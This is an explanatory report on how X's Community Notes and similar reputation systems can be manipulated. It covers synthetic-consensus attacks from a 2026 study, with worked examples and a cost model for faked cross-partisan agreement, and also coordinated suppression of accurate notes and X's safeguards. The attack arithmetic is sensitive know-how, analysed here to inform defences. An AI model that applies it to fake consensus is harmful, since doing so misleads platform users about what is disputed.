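*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) takes its tests for resistance to Sybil accounts from Cheng and Friedman. Under one test, no fake account may end up with a higher score than the attacker could have had alone. Under another, no fake account may overtake someone who used to rank above the attacker.

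Asymmetric rules resist fake accounts by computing reputation from one member's point of view. The best-known example treats each past contribution from one account to another as a pipe with a certain capacity. An account's reputation for a given member is the largest flow that can reach that member from the account. If the attacker's only real contribution to the honest network has a capacity of 3, no fake account behind it can score above 3, whatever the fakes claim about each other. *Anduin* (2026) applies the idea to a marketplace. An unfamiliar seller's score can't exceed the total the buyer has already settled with known sellers, because an attacker can't alter the buyer's own transactions. But all sellers who reach this ceiling get the same score, so the buyer can't rank them.

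A rule can pass Cheng and Friedman's tests and still fail to stop a brigade. In the pipe example, each of fifty fake accounts can score 3, so using those scores as voting weights would give the attacker a total of 150. For this reason, Stannat and colleagues look at the fake accounts' total score, and the flow rule fails their stricter standard. For voting, the limit has to apply to the combined weight of everyone behind the pipe. *MeritRank* (2022) likewise finds that several personalized rules reputed to tolerate Sybil accounts are vulnerable to them.

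Other asymmetric defenses, such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, spread trust outward from accounts known to be honest, on the assumption that few real people connect to fake accounts. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of the network defeat such methods.

The theorem is about networks of mutual reports and doesn't transfer directly to notes and ratings, but the copying argument does. The contributor score doesn't rely on a preset list of trusted accounts. If someone could duplicate every contributor and every note, including the ratings, the fake raters would have the same records as the real ones. Duplicating a million phone-verified contributors is unrealistic, so the practical barrier is the cost of an account, which is not part of the formula.

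X could add a trusted starting point, but it would then have to choose whose judgment everyone else's reputation depends on, which would be awkward for a program meant to serve people who disagree. A flow rule also gives each viewer a different set of scores, while a note needs one status for everybody.

### Does the score punish dissent?

The LessWrong post *Community Notes by X* calls the algorithm's two rounds "the weirdest part" of the system. The rounds remove raters who are bad at predicting the group's decision, even if that is because the group is wrong.

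Suppose a virologist has twenty valid ratings, mostly on notes about vaccines. She matches the final status on twelve, and on the other eight she is right and the status is wrong. Her score is 0.60, so the second round ignores all her ratings, including those on notes where everyone agrees with her. X would treat her the same as someone who got the eight wrong out of carelessness or spite.

The usual defense is that X scores raters against a bridging-based result, not a majority vote. The Community Notes guide describes the program as "not a popularity contest". The earlier example of note A, which all 20 raters on one side called helpful and all 5 on the other rejected, supports this defense. If X scored raters against the majority, those five would each lose a point for being outnumbered. Under bridging, the note stays at "needs more ratings", and nobody's record changes.

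Most disagreements with the majority bring no penalty, because most notes have no settled status and only settled notes count. Even on settled notes, a contributor is allowed to differ from the outcome about one time in three. Conservatives and progressives who vote with their own side on contested notes should therefore face little risk of a penalty.

The defense does not help the virologist, though, because she disagrees with both political sides. When a mistake is popular on both the left and the right, the algorithm counts that as broad agreement. Bridging corrects only for bias that follows the single scale on which X places its raters.

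The second divide that Andreou and Sirivianos found, over trust in institutions, creates a similar problem. People who distrust health agencies can disagree with a note that left and right both accept, and each such disagreement lowers their score. If the filter removes enough of them from the second round, the remaining raters will agree more on the notes that split the full group, which would make some notes look less contested than they are. Those raters still take part in the first round, which limits the effect. They may not usually be right, and some of them will be people the filter is meant to exclude.

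The score could also change how people vote. Contributors on X have a visible rating impact, which rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't, and newcomers must reach an impact of 5 before they can write notes. A contributor who thinks a note is misleading, but is 80 percent confident that it will become Helpful, has an 80 percent chance of matching by rating it helpful and only a 20 percent chance by rating it honestly. Resnick and Sami's design doesn't create this incentive, because a rater there gains the most influence by making the target's predictions as accurate as possible.

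A dissenter's third choice is not to rate the note. Abstaining leaves their score unchanged, so it is the safest course for a dissenter who doesn't want to lie. If informed dissenters often abstain, notes in their field will get fewer ratings and fewer objections, and a brigade will need fewer people to get a note approved.

The public data could help settle how often any of this happens. A researcher could pick out the contributors who fall below the threshold, collect the notes whose final status they opposed, and ask specialists who was right.

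## The 2026 manipulation study: accounts that only appear to disagree

In *Gaming Consensus*, published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Selvam and colleagues used the public data to examine how a patient, coordinated group could make its accounts appear to belong to opposing camps. When those accounts all support the same note, the algorithm treats one group's support as agreement across a divide. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

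Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was once an intern on the same team, which the paper discloses. Three of the four also helped write the 2022 paper that introduced the algorithm. X had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so the attack results are easier to believe. The claims about X's defenses need more caution because the paper contains no measurements of how well they work.

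### A position is a voting record

Bridging assumes that opposed positions are hard to fake, but the algorithm infers them from past ratings alone. Anyone who controls an account's votes therefore also controls, over time, where the algorithm places it. One person can run an account that has voted like a progressive and another that has voted like a conservative, and the algorithm will treat them as opponents. The attack requires no software bug or break-in. Rater reputation is also a weak defense, because X computes it from the same ratings as the account's position.

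Note A from the earlier example had 20 supporters at −0.5 and 5 opponents at +0.5, which gave it a score of 0.16 and a slope of −1. If one person controls six accounts that the algorithm places at +0.5, and all six rate the note helpful, then six of the eleven ratings at +0.5 are favorable and the average there rises from 0 to 0.55. The line from 1 at −0.5 to 0.55 at +0.5 passes through 0.77 at position zero. Subtracting the baseline of 0.34 leaves a score of 0.43, which is above the threshold, and the slope of −0.45 is within the limit.

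Fifty extra supporters at −0.5 did not help the same note, and at position zero it took about a hundred to meet both conditions. The number of fake accounts needed depends on how many honest people they have to outweigh on the side they pretend to belong to. If 50 people at +0.5 had rejected note A instead of 5, the attacker would have needed about 50 accounts. The attack therefore needs the fewest accounts against notes that few people on one side have rated, and the number of ratings per note has been falling.

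### How many notes were vulnerable

Selvam and colleagues tested notes less than two weeks old from the public data of late January 2025, because X locks the status of older ones. For each note, they estimated the smallest number of extra ratings that would raise its score above 0.40. Their procedure adds the single rating that would raise the score most, refits the note and repeats until the note passes. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

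| Notes with a score below | Fake accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of Helpful status) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7 percent figure in the paper's abstract is based on fake accounts that can take any position between −1 and 1. Some real contributors hold positions that extreme, but the accounts in the simulation reached only about −0.4 to 0.4, so 7 percent is the better-supported figure. The accounts also did not need exact positions. When Selvam and colleagues moved each one by a random amount of up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99 percent of cases.

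None of the notes below −0.05 could pass with so few ratings, so a small group could not rescue a note that people of all views reject. Notes scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 already had some support that position did not explain. They were the easiest targets, and some were vulnerable despite having many ratings. Selvam and colleagues describe the notes in the lower half as "lower quality", but a score measures agreement, and some of these notes may be accurate but not yet seen by the right raters. The table shows how often a group could override the normal process, not how often it could publish a falsehood.

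### Why a "not helpful" vote can raise a score

A "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score more than any other rating. This follows from how the algorithm fits a note when rater positions stay fixed. Each rating can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating minus the baseline on the vertical axis. The algorithm draws the straight line that best fits these points, subject to the penalties. The line's steepness is the note slope, and its height at position zero is the note score.

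Suppose 20 people at −0.5 have rated a note, all favorably, and nobody else has. There are no points near zero, so the line's height there depends on its slope. With the penalties weighted as X weights them, the score is about 0.24 and the slope about −0.60. Then someone at −1 rates the note "not helpful". The new point pulls down the left end of the line, and since the 20 ratings hold the line roughly in place at −0.5, the right side rises. The slope flattens to about −0.41, and the score rises to about 0.27.

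The algorithm's inference has some logic, because a camp's support for a note looks a little less partisan when an extreme member of that camp dislikes the note. But a vote against a note should not bring it closer to publication, and Selvam and colleagues call this property arguably undesirable. It appears only when the existing raters sit close together and the new rater lies further out on the same side. X's separate requirement of support from both sides would also keep the note in this example from being published.

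### What ten ratings cost

To find out which expense matters most to an attacker, Selvam and colleagues built a simple cost model for one note:

*cost = analysis + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating)*

X requires a verified phone number, so an account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan in the United States. A rating takes about ten seconds, which costs about five cents in labor at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour. Analyzing the public data costs almost nothing. Any contributor can rate any note, so each rating takes one account. Ten ratings therefore cost $30 for accounts and $0.50 for labor, or $30.50.

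This estimate could be too low or too high. It covers only one month of a phone plan, although an account must be six months old to join, and it does not separately count the ratings that give each account its history. But an attacker who used the same ten accounts on twenty notes in a month would still pay $30 for the phones and only $10 for the ratings, or $2 a note. The relative sizes of the expenses are more reliable than the total. Accounts cost far more than anything else, even with a bulk discount on phone numbers.

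Many obvious countermeasures therefore hurt honest people more than attackers. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, would cost the attacker a few more cents and slow every volunteer. A higher score threshold would make manipulation harder, but it would also hold back good notes. Stricter identity checks would directly raise the attacker's largest expense, but they would also shut out some legitimate contributors. Requiring real names would also expose contributors to retaliation from the people they correct, which is why they now work under automatically generated aliases.

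Adding a second dimension to the model would force an attacker to fake two kinds of disagreement at once. Selvam and colleagues worry that the algorithm might then reward agreement across differences in writing style, tone or humor, which have nothing to do with viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos later found that the second dimension tracks trust in institutions, which makes this less of a concern but does not show that two dimensions would be harder to fake in practice.

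### X's safeguards and their side effects

X surrounds the basic model with other checks, and Selvam and colleagues discuss how several of them would affect this attack.

Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts whose ratings coincide more than chance would explain. X then either drops those ratings or refits the model without them to see which notes' scores change sharply. In May 2025 X extended the detection to coordination between note writers and raters, as described in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). In its announcement, reproduced by Social Media Today, X says that the algorithm "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best matched to the attack, because the pattern becomes easier to see as a group reuses the same accounts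 on more notes. Detection has much less evidence to work with when a group acts only once.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* found that raters return to notes on the same authors' posts far more often than they would if they chose at random, and that the most active raters do this most. Two strangers who follow the same few politicians can therefore build up very similar records without coordinating. There is no good baseline for how much similarity to expect among independent raters, so X has to choose between missing some brigades and discounting some of these raters.

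A simpler rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of zero before a note can appear. It stops an ordinary one-sided brigade, but synthetic consensus is designed to provide support from both sides. In the example, the 20 genuine supporters meet the minimum at −0.5 and the six fake accounts meet it at +0.5, so the rule makes the attack only slightly harder. Among honest users, it mainly affects notes that few people on one side have seen. Note B, which has four supporters at +0.5, would only just meet the minimum, and in a small language even a good note may never get four helpful ratings from each side.

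X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, which would be roughly 1,300 people if the share covers everyone in the December 2025 data. A note whose score falls too far has to collect more ratings. The check addresses a real problem, since about 20 percent of raters cast about 80 percent of all ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* reran X's algorithm with different sets of raters and found that whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen very active people. The check would not exclude a small group that attacks a single note, because its members would not be active enough. It would affect accounts that someone used on a large scale, but also notes that dedicated volunteers had rated honestly before anyone else did.

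Another check raises the score a note needs from 0.40 to 0.50 when many raters tick the same complaint, such as unreliable sources. The attacker in the example would then need eleven accounts instead of six. The check depends on honest raters filling in the optional part of the form, and a hostile group could also use it to hold back a good note.

Delaying a note's publication gives honest raters time to respond. In March 2025 X began holding every note that qualified for Helpful status for 30 minutes, while showing it as a preview to attract ratings. If a statistical model predicts that the note will later lose the status, the hold can last up to 180 minutes. In the example, three more honest "not helpful" ratings at +0.5 would bring note A back down from 0.43 to 0.37 before the public saw it.

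Accurate notes also have to wait. X set the model to delay at most 60 percent of the notes that eventually keep Helpful status, up from a limit of 25 percent before the change. *The trust consensus paradox*, a report by the disinformation research group ISD, gives a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, while most people who see a post do so in the first few hours. An extra three hours is small next to 15, but the delay matters most for notes that would otherwise have appeared quickly.

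### Asking a sample

The defenses above all let attackers choose which notes to rate. X's newest safeguard, which Selvam and colleagues designed and deployed, takes away some of that choice. The safeguard relies on an older feature that X built to bring in raters with different views. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes this feature, which includes a contributors-only tab with ten posts whose notes need more ratings and notifications inviting people to rate particular notes.

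For the new check, X calculates a second score using only the ratings it requested, known as the population sample. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, the note cannot gain Helpful status. Everyone can still rate whatever they like, and all ratings still count toward the main score.

In the example, suppose X had asked five people at −0.5 and five at +0.5 to rate note A, none of them controlled by the attacker. They would probably have split as the honest raters did, giving the note a score of 0.16 in the sample, compared with 0.43 overall. From the gap of 0.27, X could tell that the note's support had come from people it did not ask.

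To close that gap, an attacker needs accounts inside the sample. If X asks one contributor in a hundred about each note, an attacker who wants ten ratings in the sample needs about 1,000 accounts. In the cost model, the $30 for accounts is then multiplied by 100, which brings the total to about $3,000. Even then, fewer than ten of the accounts would be in the sample nearly half the time. A government or a large company could easily afford $3,000, but it would also have to run 1,000 phone-verified accounts without X noticing a pattern.

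The hundredfold increase depends on fake accounts being no more likely than honest ones to receive a request. It also depends on the requested ratings being a random sample, but the people who answer notifications are volunteers, who may be more partisan or less busy than those who ignore them. If only a handful of people answer, the second score can differ widely from the first by chance, and X may hold back a good note. This would probably affect notes in small languages most, as the rule on support from both sides does.

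### What the simulation left out

Selvam and colleagues tested only the basic model, without the safeguards, and do not report how many notes would remain vulnerable with all the safeguards on. Their data also predates the waiting period introduced in March 2025 and the extended detection introduced that May. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as a measure of how much X's security depends on its additional checks.

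The simulation also let only the attacker add ratings. On the live site, a note that gains Helpful status becomes visible to millions of people and attracts new ratings, which may push it back down unless the attacker keeps countering them. But the study may also have underestimated the danger, because its step-by-step search does not always find the smallest number of ratings needed, and Selvam and colleagues mention several ways a more careful attacker could do better.

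Selvam and colleagues did not manipulate notes on the live site or search past ratings for signs of manipulation. The coordinated campaigns that journalists have documented are simpler. *Get Noted* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, found Telegram channels that asked their subscribers to vote down notes on the channels' own posts, a tactic that does not require accounts to appear to disagree. Independent simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also focus on minorities of raters that suppress good notes.

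### Who benefits from open code and data

X publishes nearly everything an attacker would want to know. Selvam and colleagues point out that Netflix and Amazon, whose recommenders use related methods, reveal much less. The researchers ran all their experiments on a single powerful machine in at most 100 hours, so a well-funded attacker could easily handle the computing. Open data makes the analysis nearly free, and the researchers see no way to make it much more expensive without giving up the program's commitment to transparency.

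The designers knew about this from the start. In the Asterisk interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team says that with an open data set and an open algorithm, "you can't just naively add up" ratings. Openness ruled out methods that depend on secrecy. Population sampling suits an open system well, because an attacker can know exactly how it works and still not control who receives a request.

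Auditors have made good use of the same material. In his essay *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a simplified version of the algorithm. He also used the public documentation to explain a check that few users would have heard of. The algorithm ran many times with random extreme ratings added, and a note had to score at least 0.32 even at the low end of the results. Other outsiders have reproduced X's published statuses, measured how much depends on the most active raters, and found the second dimension of disagreement. *Gaming Consensus* led to a new defense, which X deployed before the paper came out.

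The documented benefits of openness are therefore larger than the documented harms, though the comparison is somewhat biased toward openness because successful attackers would try to stay hidden. Part of the study required training models on the text of notes, which X's developer terms forbid outsiders from doing. Independent researchers would need permission to repeat that part, but attackers can ignore the terms.

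Open code also lets a weakness spread to other platforms. Meta first built its system on X's published algorithm, according to the *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), in which Meta sought advice from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions. Anyone who learns to fake agreement on X therefore has a head start on Facebook and Instagram, although Meta's version may have different safeguards. The Board has since advised Meta to leave countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks out of the program, because community notes there could become "a vector for manipulation". Meta does not publish its ratings, so outside researchers cannot repeat the 2026 study on its notes to find out how many a small group could get published.

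## Suppressed notes: how a small group can block agreement

A group can hide a good note on X using accounts from only one side, all with genuine voting records, whereas publishing a bad note requires accounts that appear to disagree with one another. A note correcting a party's posts needs support from people who hold that party's views, so supporters who want no corrections can block it without disguising their own views.

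### Why each side has a veto

In the earlier example, 15 of the 20 raters at −0.5 and 4 of the 5 at +0.5 rated Note B helpful, which gave it a score of 0.435, enough to appear. If five more accounts at +0.5 rate it "not helpful", approval at +0.5 falls from 80 to 40 percent and the score falls to 0.235. The note disappears, although 19 of its 30 raters call it helpful. One hostile account there would be enough to hide the note, because its "not helpful" rating would lower the score to 0.37.

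More support from the other side can't restore the note. If every rater at −0.5 called it helpful, the score would rise only to 0.36, because approval at +0.5 would still be 40 percent. The note would need 13 new supporters at +0.5, where only five honest people had rated it. In this simple setting, because X limits the note slope, a note that everybody at −0.5 likes needs approval from about half the raters at +0.5. Any group that can keep approval on its own side below half can therefore block the note.

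The veto is deliberate, since without it the side with more contributors could attach its notes to the other side's posts at will. But people can vote against a note because it is wrong or because it is inconvenient, and the ratings look the same either way.

Partisans therefore have a reason to organize. Indicator, which covers online deception, described a misleading post accusing the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi of calling all Hindus violent. Some contributors said the post needed no note, and nine days later it still had no visible fact check.

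Most of the safeguards X has added don't help a blocked note, because they can only keep notes off the site. Correlated-rater detection could help if X discards the coordinated ratings altogether.

### A simulation in which the right answer is known

Wrongly hidden notes are hard to count because no record shows which real notes deserved to appear. So in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues at Indiana University simulated notes whose quality they knew. They gave each note a true helpfulness and slant, and each simulated rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They generated ratings from the formula that X's algorithm assumes, with some randomness, and tuned the simulation until its mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings matched the real site's.

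The researchers ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings alone and compared its decisions with the correct ones, which were to publish a note only if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true slant was between −0.5 and 0.5. Each of the main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings spread as unevenly across notes and raters as they are on X.

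Truong and colleagues counted errors in four ways. The last column of the table comes from a smaller test in which 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes.

| Error rate | What it measures | Result when everyone rated everything |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay hidden | 1.3% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% |
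| Waste | Share of hidden notes that are helpful | 0.5% |

The suppression rate and the waste rate can differ widely. Suppose 35 of 100 notes deserve publication, and the algorithm hides 14 of them along with all 65 bad ones. The suppression rate is 14 of 35, or 40 percent, but the waste rate is 14 of 79, or about 18 percent. Someone who sampled hidden notes at random might conclude that the system works well.

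In the larger datasets, where most raters never see most notes, the algorithm hid far more good notes even though every rater was honest. The suppression rate was 30 to 40 percent in the paper's baseline case and above 40 percent across the conditions that were varied. Missing ratings may not explain the whole increase, since the larger datasets also had a wider spread of note quality. The rate passed 80 percent when raters differed greatly in how easily they approved of notes. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of the published ones were unhelpful. Both errors were less common when people mostly rated notes from the opposing side.

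Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who vote honestly on notes that don't deserve publication and reverse their votes on notes that do. When about 12 percent of raters did this every time, the algorithm hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. These raters didn't coordinate, and each voted down whatever looked good. When they reversed their votes only about 70 percent of the time, it took more than 20 percent of raters to produce the same result.

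Coordinated bad raters attacked only good notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20 percent of the pool, the algorithm published about 1 percent of the targeted notes, down from about 20 percent without the attack. Good notes that leaned the other way fared as before. The damage began when roughly 5 percent of raters took part. The attack was easier when raters were polarized or concentrated on one side's notes. Depending on the mix, it took between 5 and 19 percent of raters to hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

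### Why the reputation filter fails

In the simulation, X's filter against raters with poor records removed almost all the bad raters as long as there were few of them. Once they made up around 12 percent of raters, they had enough influence to change the final note statuses that X uses to judge them, so their votes matched those statuses and the filter let them through. Even when the filter caught many coordinated attackers, most of the people it removed were honest.

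Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the filter's failure, but another of their results suggests that this isn't the main cause. When they switched the filter off, the error rates hardly changed. If the filter had been preventing a collapse below 12 percent, removing it should have made the error rates there much worse.

The bad raters' votes alone don't explain the collapse either. If 12 percent of the raters on each side reject a note and everyone else likes it, its score is 0.54 with the earlier baseline of 0.34. Hiding it would take rejections from 26 percent of each side. The rest of the effect probably comes from the rating model, which has only one dimension for disagreement. In a simulation without political camps, the most regular disagreement is between the bad raters and everyone else, so the fitting procedure may treat the bad raters as one camp and good notes as appealing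 only to the other. The model also penalizes note scores more heavily than slopes, which encourages this.

The filter is also the only one of X's added safeguards that Truong and colleagues describe using. The simulated ratings were only values, with no reasons ticked and no requests from X, so checks that depend on such information could not be applied. The percentages therefore describe the core algorithm plus the filter. Most of the missing safeguards only make publication harder, so the main uncertainty is how many bad raters correlated-rater detection would have caught.

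Twelve percent of X's roughly 1.3 million raters would be more than 150,000 people. The simulated saboteurs rated randomly assigned notes, whereas a real group can concentrate on the few notes it cares about. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and eleven people could supply 12 percent of those. Eleven votes on one note would lower its average enough to hide it if it had barely qualified, but they would not distort the model for the whole site.

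### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

Indicator found that five accounts worked to defend 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates during the United Kingdom's 2024 general election. The five regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which tell other contributors that a post isn't misleading, sometimes with identical text. They also voted down 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts. The posts lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual. Indicator describes the operation as possibly the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes.

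Identical wording and a near-perfect record of opposition are strong evidence that the accounts shared an aim, and two of the five were active almost only during the election. This doesn't establish who ran them. One person could have controlled all five, or five volunteers could have found one another online. Neither the Conservative Party's press office nor X answered Indicator's questions. Indicator found that some of the group's objections were reasonable and some of its attempts to block notes failed.

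The pattern also doesn't establish whether the five accounts caused the losses. Notes on a prime minister's posts attract many opponents during an election, most of whom will have no connection to a network. The most direct test would be to rerun X's algorithm on the public data without the five accounts' ratings and count how many of the lost notes would have stayed up.

### How often notes disappear anyway

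Notes often disappear even when nobody has found a campaign against them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from November 2022 to July 2024. X had displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 13,202 of those (30.2 percent) later lost Helpful status.

Notes disappeared more often when they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. A prime minister's posts during an election fit that description, so the fair comparison for the UK network is with notes on other prominent politicians' posts. But Chuai and colleagues found that notes on posts by right-leaning authors were less likely to disappear than notes on posts by left-leaning ones, so the party of the targeted posts doesn't by itself explain the unusual losses.

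Displaying a note changes who rates it. Ratings per 15 minutes rose by 39 percent when a note first appeared, with increases of 17 percent for notes that kept their status and 90 percent for notes that later lost it. Most of the new votes were favorable, even for notes that lost their status.

To find out who was voting against the notes, Chuai and colleagues compared raters' past votes with those of each note's author. Raters who had usually agreed with the author became more supportive after the note appeared, and those who had usually disagreed became more hostile. These opponents cast only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the scores of the notes that had vanished rose more than the scores of those that had stayed up.

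Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic voting than because of poor quality. They point out that raters who were neither allies nor opponents of the author mostly liked the notes, and that opponents voted down notes that cited reliable sources. The rerun is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because removing a note's critics raises its score whether or not the critics are right. The researchers also acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. The data end before X introduced its waiting period for new notes, so the share of notes that disappear may have changed since.

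In the same data, a displayed note had 183 ratings on average. If a note has 90 raters on each side and 80 percent of them approve, five extra "not helpful" ratings on one side lower its score by about 0.02. Five accounts can therefore take down a note that scores close to 0.40 or one that has few ratings so far. They are unlikely to take down a note that has many ratings and scores well above 0.40.

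A Telegram channel can mobilize many more people. In March 2025, Shadow of Ezra, a channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, posted from its X account that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim reached Helpful status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note lost its status, according to CJR, which found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The appeal was clearly coordinated and probably caused the note to lose its status, but this is not certain because three in ten displayed notes lose their status anyway.

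### Blocked notes without a known brigade

A false rumor about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026, met the same resistance without any sign of organization. During the count, an automated Associated Press feed loaded about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, and a minute later loaded the votes for another group, including the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. But someone had taken a screenshot during that minute, and posts spread claiming that he had received none of 24,000 votes and that this proved fraud.

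In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), the misinformation researcher Renée DiResta examined 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one correctly debunked the claim, many with links to the county's official results, and eight argued that the claim was true. X published none of the 60. A Trump administration prosecutor had checked the county's records and called the claim false, so readers could accept the correction without trusting the other party.

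A lack of ratings can't explain the outcome. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes that lack ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, and it classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can effectively veto a basic fact check. She thinks Community Notes works very well against scams, miracle cures and fake images, which have no political constituency. When one side badly wants to believe a claim, the algorithm tests only whether people who disagree about the claim can agree on a note, not whether the claim is true.

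The figures DiResta reports don't show who voted against the notes, so they can't rule out a brigade. But the notes could also have failed without one, if a few thousand people who sincerely believed the election was stolen had each voted down every correction they came across.

A much larger count contains less information about the cause. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes a review by the media watchdog NewsGuard of 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections. On October 20, 13 of the posts, or 6.9 percent, had a visible note. One post without a note, up since March, presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as fraud in favor of Democrats. A judge had ordered the extension because a new rule had confused voters about where to vote.

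By NewsGuard's count, the system missed most of these posts, but the reported figures don't include how many had notes waiting for approval. Some of the posts may have had good notes that partisans blocked. Others may have had notes that hardly anyone rated, or no notes for anyone to block.

An earlier count is more useful here because it covered misleading posts for which contributors had written accurate notes. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, had examined 283 such posts about the 2024 US elections. The accurate notes were not displayed on 209 of them, or 74 percent. Those notes had failed to gain approval, but the count doesn't distinguish notes that raters disagreed on from notes that too few people rated.

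### Telling the causes apart

X's public data can narrow down why a particular note failed. The signs in this table are typical, not conclusive.

| Evidence | Too few ratings | Sincere disagreement | Organized blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the note | Few, or nearly all from one side | Many from both sides | Any number |
| Who voted "not helpful" | Hardly anyone | Many accounts with little else in common | The same accounts on many notes |
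| Score after removing the suspect accounts | Still too few ratings to tell | Still below 0.40 | Often above 0.40 |

An analyst should first count the ratings from each side, since this is the easiest check. A note with 60 ratings from one side and two from the other has too few from the other side, even though its total is high. If there are plenty of ratings from both sides, the analyst can list the accounts that voted against the note and see how often the same accounts appear together on other notes. Rerunning the algorithm without the accounts that often appear together shows how much they mattered. Removing any critics helps a note, so the analyst also needs to rerun the algorithm without the same number of randomly chosen critics from the same side. If that raises the score just as much, the suspected accounts had no special influence.

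The timing of hostile ratings is limited evidence of coordination. A burst soon after a note is displayed could be a response to a call on Telegram, but Chuai and colleagues found that display itself brings a surge of votes and turns the author's usual opponents against the note.

No test on the ratings can distinguish sincere partisans who agreed to vote together from those who voted the same way on their own. The proof that Shadow of Ezra had organized its subscribers came from the Telegram posts. X can check a little more than outsiders because it has the phone numbers behind contributors' aliases and could look for people with several accounts.

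Elon Musk, X's owner, made an accusation of this kind on February 20, 2025, when he wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix it. His evidence, as quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (2025), was a post he shared that called polls showing 57 percent approval for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, "not credible", and his own claim that Zelensky controlled the poll. If Zelensky did control it, that would be a reason to doubt a note that cited the poll, but not evidence that any government or news organization had organized the ratings. To support that accusation, Musk would have needed to show accounts that voted together or instructions to vote.

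Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that X publishes, since their coordinated attackers cut that share from about 20 percent to about 1 percent. This would require knowing which side a note belongs to, but the algorithm's own estimates of slant become less accurate under attack. The check would also flag cases like the Los Angeles rumor, where nearly every correction failed and nobody has found a brigade.

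Chuai and colleagues suggest that X detect and exclude coordinated ratings, and that platforms let expert fact-checkers take the lead on politically charged topics. Expert review would have helped in Los Angeles, where county records settled the question. It would also take away raters' veto on the subjects where they use it most, and many people who believed the rumor already distrust fact-checkers.

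## Review bombing of games and films

Review bombing is a sudden mass of hostile ratings, often over something other than the product's quality. It does damage immediately because shops and review sites show an average from the first ratings on, whereas a blocked Community Note stays hidden. The people behind it are usually more like members of a chat group than one person with many accounts. Many of them own the product, and most seem to mean what they write.

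### The Last of Us Part II on Metacritic

Metacritic, a site that collects reviews of games, films, television and music, gives each game two scores. One summarizes professional reviews on a scale of 0 to 100. The other, the User Score, is a plain average of ratings from 0 to 10 by registered users, who don't have to prove they have played the game.

Sony released *The Last of Us Part II* on June 19, 2020. The horror game has two female leads, one of them a bodybuilder, and a same-sex romance. Leaks in April had already turned a vocal group of players against it, according to Kotaku Australia. The site also cited a Forbes count of more than 5,000 user reviews half a day after release, though the game takes 25 to 30 hours to finish. "This is a political statement, not a video game," one reviewer wrote. At about the time of the Forbes count, the game's Metacritic User Score was 3.4 out of 10,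 while critics had given it 95 out of 100. A few weeks later, GamesIndustry.biz's *Metacritic now delays user reviews* reported that the User Score had recovered to 5.5, based on more than 130,000 ratings.

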